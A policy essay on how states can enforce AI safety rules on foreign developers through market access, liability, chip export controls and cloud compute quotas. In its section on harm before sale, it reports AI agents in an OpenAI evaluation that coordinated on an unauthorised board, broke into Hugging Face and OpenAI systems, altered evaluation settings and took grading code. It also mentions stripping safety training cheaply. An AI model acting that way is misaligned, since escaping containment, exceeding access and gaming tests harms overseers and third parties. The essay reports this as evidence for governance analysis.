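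*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free programs that run compressed models on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company can see how people use them. Users can also remove a model's safety training. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers did this with ten examples of bad behaviour, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid retraining service, so closed models can have the same weakness, but the maker of a closed model can at least shut the customer's account. An open-weight model that passes a regulator's test may become unsafe soon after somebody downloads it.

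States can still bar much of the commercial use of open-weight models. The largest ones don't fit on a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. So most people who want to use it need a hosting company, such as Fireworks in the United States. A government can order local hosts to drop a model and forbid banks, hospitals and software firms from building on it. It can also hold companies liable for harm done by the altered models they use. Gomes notes that EU product liability law already does this.

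These measures do more to protect residents of the importing state than to pressure the developer, which may earn nothing when another company hosts its model. A developer loses more from a ban if it also sells access itself. MiniMax, for example, gets 63% of its revenue from its developer platform and other services for businesses.

Gomes objects that restrictions push use from auditable cloud services to private machines and foreign providers, where it is hidden. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff at their organisations were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is evidence that people ignore their employers' rules, but a bank that built its systems on a banned model would be risking far more than an employee who pastes a document into a chatbot. A ban on commercial use would probably deter most established businesses, though it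 would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

### Harm before anything is on sale

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

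The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

A ban on selling the model under test wouldn't have stopped any of this, because the agents were working on a test rather than for a customer. Similarly, a port can't enforce its rules on a tanker that sails past without stopping.

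But OpenAI also sells products. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and governments can make access to those users depend on how the company runs its laboratory. They could require it to isolate agents properly during tests, report escapes within days and let outside experts examine its containment. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI after the summer's incidents suggest that it may be considering such conditions.

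The chance of being caught is the weak part of this reply. The Hugging Face break-in was likely to become known because it involved another company's system, but an escape that stays inside the developer's own network might not be discovered by outsiders. If they would learn of only one such failure in twenty, a threat to 20% of revenue would be an expected loss of 1% of revenue, which wouldn't justify spending much on security. Required reporting and inspections would help by raising the chance of being caught.

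The penalty also comes after the damage. This may be acceptable for a break-in that a company can recover from, since the developer has a reason to prevent the next one, but a later penalty is little use against a single catastrophic accident. A developer that has never sold anything also has no sales to lose.

Authorities at home have other options. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court in the company's home state can order it to change how it runs its tests, even if the model never goes on sale.

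### Governments that back their developers

A host state may want its developers to succeed for military or economic reasons, and it can pay them to ignore foreign rules. Replacing MiniMax's foreign revenue would cost the Chinese government roughly $140 million a year at early 2026 levels, which it could easily afford. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If a third of that came from abroad, replacing it would have cost the US government about $11 billion. Washington could afford even that if it thought national security was at stake, but a subsidy would not win back the foreign users, who would be getting used to a competitor's product.

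Retaliation may be cheaper for the host state than a subsidy. The United States could threaten importing states on behalf of its AI companies, as it did over IMO's Net-Zero Framework. An importing government will therefore enforce a rule only if the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the loss of the product plus any retaliation by the host state. A powerful host state needs to deter only the few governments whose markets matter most.

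Importing states can make retaliation less likely by choosing narrow cases. If regulators suspend one model over a fault they can demonstrate and the developer can fix in a week, the company will probably fix it rather than wait for its government to win a trade dispute. xAI, an American company, promised safeguards when three Asian governments blocked Grok. A general ban on American AI would unite the companies and their government, since no single developer could end it by behaving better.

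It also helps if governments act together, because the host state then has to punish many trading partners at once, including some it needs. Trager and colleagues propose a threat of losing certification, which would give a government more to lose by giving in, unless it left the agreement altogether.

### Products that are hard to refuse

Many importing states couldn't replace foreign AI with their own. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Developers know that a country whose hospitals, courts and software firms rely on American models would suffer quickly if it shut them all out.

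A market would suffer much less from losing one AI developer than from losing all of them. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If customers can switch that easily for business reasons, a regulator can credibly threaten to suspend one developer while others stay on the market. The suspended developer would lose customers to its rivals, and some may never come back.

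This argument fails when all the leading developers break the same rule, or when one model is so far ahead that customers won't accept another. A government could still refuse new versions while leaving the old ones in use, much as the US aviation regulator blocked new flights by Mexican airlines but let existing ones continue. The country would miss out on improvements, but that is easier to bear than losing systems its hospitals already use.

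Open-weight models also give a state a fallback when it suspends a foreign service, provided it can run a good one on local servers. This makes it easier to threaten the developer of a closed model, even though copies of open-weight models weaken a ban on the developer that released them. Gomes considers open-weight models one of the few realistic ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity.

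### Withholding chips and cloud computing

States can also threaten to cut off a developer's supplies rather than its sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in the scheme of Trager and colleagues, states without certified regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a chip registry, then add random audits and records of who holds each chip, and later add security features built into the chips.

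Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make what the developers need. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control.

Withholding chips works on several developers who would hardly notice the loss of foreign customers:

- one that is still training its first model and has nothing to sell
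- one that gives its models away
- one whose government makes up for its lost sales
- one that sells only at home or to other non-party states

It can also work before any harm occurs, whereas a market ban has to wait for a product or an incident.

Smugglers still get some chips past the controls, however. Gomes reports that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips. That many could run an existing model for a good many users, because running a model takes much less computing than training it, but they would be of little use for the largest training runs. Belfield expects that by 2030 one such run could need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when he wrote.

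He acknowledges that the plan depends on a shortage of chips holding developers back, which it will do less if they find much more efficient methods or learn to train models on many scattered machines. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under severe American export restrictions, and claimed that it rivalled the best closed models at a fraction of the cost.

Developers can rent chips in another country instead of owning them. Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* argues that American and South Korean export laws were built around shipments and don't clearly cover an engineer who logs in to a foreign data centre. It proposes a "compute quota", a limit on how much computing a customer may use over time. Someone who rents a hundred GPUs for two days of testing would stay within the quota, but six months of continuous training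 on the same GPUs would count for about ninety times as much. Cloud companies would have to share customer records to prevent a developer from splitting the work between several of them under different names.

Cloud access has a big advantage over chip exports for enforcement. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day and restore service once the customer complies, while a chip that has left the country keeps working for years whatever its owner does. Cutting off cloud access is therefore more like detaining a ship than an export ban is.

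Few states can use either method. Brazil and Kenya can refuse to buy an AI service, but neither makes advanced chips or is home to a global cloud company. The countries with those industries haven't settled on a policy. In early March 2026 the US Department of Commerce circulated a draft rule that would have required a licence for almost every export of AI chips, to any country, but it withdrew the draft on 13 March.

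### A small haven, a mid-sized state and a great power

Market access should work best against a developer in a small haven. Suppose a developer in El Salvador earns 5% of its revenue at home and 70% in strict markets. If it had a one-in-two chance of being caught, and could keep half of its sales in those markets through resellers after a ban, it would still expect to lose about 17% of its revenue by cheating. Its government would have little to retaliate with. The exceptions are businesses that don't want lawful customers, such as a company selling disinformation or hacking tools. They would probably have to rent their computing abroad, so cloud companies could do more about them than customs officers or market regulators.

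A developer in a mid-sized state has a larger home market and a government that can offer some help. If the developer earns 40% of its revenue at home and 30% in strict markets, its expected loss on the same assumptions is 7.5%. That is enough to make it comply with a rule that costs 5%, but not one that costs 10%, so the result depends on how many other states join. Such a state would also be vulnerable to losing its chip supply. South Korea, which has its own AI law and is an unlikely target, began distributing the first part of a national pool of 10,000 GPUs in March 2026. A country building up computing on that scale with imported chips would find it hard to continue if its suppliers stopped selling.

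A developer in the United States earns most of its revenue at home. Foreign governments acting together might persuade Anthropic to accept a rule that cost a few per cent of revenue, such as outside testing or incident reports. They could hardly make it delay its best models by a year, because it would fall behind its American rivals in the market that brings in two thirds of its revenue. They also have no realistic way to withhold chips. Dutch and Taiwanese companies control essential steps in chipmaking, but the Dutch and Taiwanese governments depend on the United States for defence and are unlikely to cut off its supply.

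MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gets most of its revenue abroad, so foreign regulators have more commercial influence over it than over Anthropic. But the Chinese government could cover any revenue it lost, and many Chinese developers publish their weights. Chip controls hurt Chinese developers more than losing a market would, and the United States already uses them for strategic reasons. A developer gains nothing by complying with a safety rule if it won't get the chips either way. To enforce such a rule with chip controls, the United States would have to promise to relax them for Chinese developers that complied, and be willing to keep that promise.
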